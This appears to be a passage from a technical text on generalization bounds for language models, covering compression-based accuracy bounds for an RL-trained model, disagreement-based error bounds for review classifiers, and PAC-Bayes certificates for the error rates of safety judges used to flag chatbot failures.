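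In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) set lower bounds on a model's accuracy at mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first trained Qwen3.5-4B with ordinary reinforcement learning. They then trained a second copy to imitate it by adjusting very few parameters, and rounded those parameters to five possible values. Only the second copy's changes count toward $C$. With 456,285 mathematics problems, changes that compress to 7,000 bits, less than a kilobyte, would lower the bound by about 8 percentage points.

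Earlier compression bounds did not allow for a model that answers the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Zhu and colleagues drew the random numbers for each answer in advance, which made the answer a fixed function of the question, those numbers and the model. Their guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the second copy's measured accuracy, and above the original model's accuracy in all four fields.

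These bounds hold only if the questions the model receives in deployment come from the same distribution as the training questions. Zhu and colleagues also give a bound for a different distribution, but it needs labeled examples from that distribution. If those examples had no influence on the model, the compression penalty disappears and only sampling error remains, which makes the bound equivalent to the direct sampling method.

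Bazinet and colleagues bound a large model's error through a simpler model that approximates it. The large model's error is at most the simpler model's error plus the rate at which the two disagree, and measuring that rate requires only unlabeled examples. They applied this to Amazon review classifiers built on DistilBERT and GPT-2, using a loss with a maximum of 0.18. The bound for DistilBERT was 0.059, with a test loss of 0.012. The bound for GPT-2 was barely informative at 0.152, with a test loss of 0.010.

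The disagreement rate is useful even without a certificate for either model. Bazinet and colleagues showed that storing the two classifiers at four bits per parameter changes their predictions on at most about 2% of reviews. A company that switches to the four-bit version knows that its error rate will rise by at most about 2 percentage points, as long as the reviews still come from the same distribution.

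### Certifying the judge

Every failure rate in this section is based on a judge's verdicts, which can be wrong. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) bound the judge's error rate, which is how often its verdict on a prompt and answer differs from the correct label. They adapted existing safety judges, such as Llama Guard, by training tiny additions to them. The smallest addition to an 8-billion-parameter judge took 80 bits.

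On BeaverTails, a collection of about 300,000 labeled answers, the guaranteed upper bounds on five judges' error rates ranged from 16.9% to 22.6%. With this many examples, the penalty for an 80-bit addition is less than one percentage point, so the bound consists almost entirely of the judge's actual error on these data. LoRA, the standard method for such additions, gave a vacuous bound of 100% because its additions took up to 28 million bits, but it was 2.1 to 6.7 points more accurate on test data.

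Errors of this size are much larger than the rate of a rare failure. The chatbot's true failure rate can exceed the rate of flagged answers by at most the judge's error rate. If a 16.9% limit on the judge's error rate applied to the chatbot's own conversations, the limit on the failure rate from 10,000 users' prompts would rise from 1.2% to 18.1%, and the confidence would drop to 90% because either of the two limits could fail. Having people check the answers that the judge passed would be more informative. If they examined 3,000 of these answers at random and found no failures, they could conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the passed answers were failures.

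The judge's certificate is also tied to the model it judges. Lamb and colleagues state that changing that model, its sampling settings, its system prompt or the distribution of prompts creates a new distribution and requires recomputing the certificate. For a finished judge, this takes one pass over a labeled sample from the new distribution. An operator who updates the chatbot therefore needs newly labeled answers to find out how reliable the judge still is.
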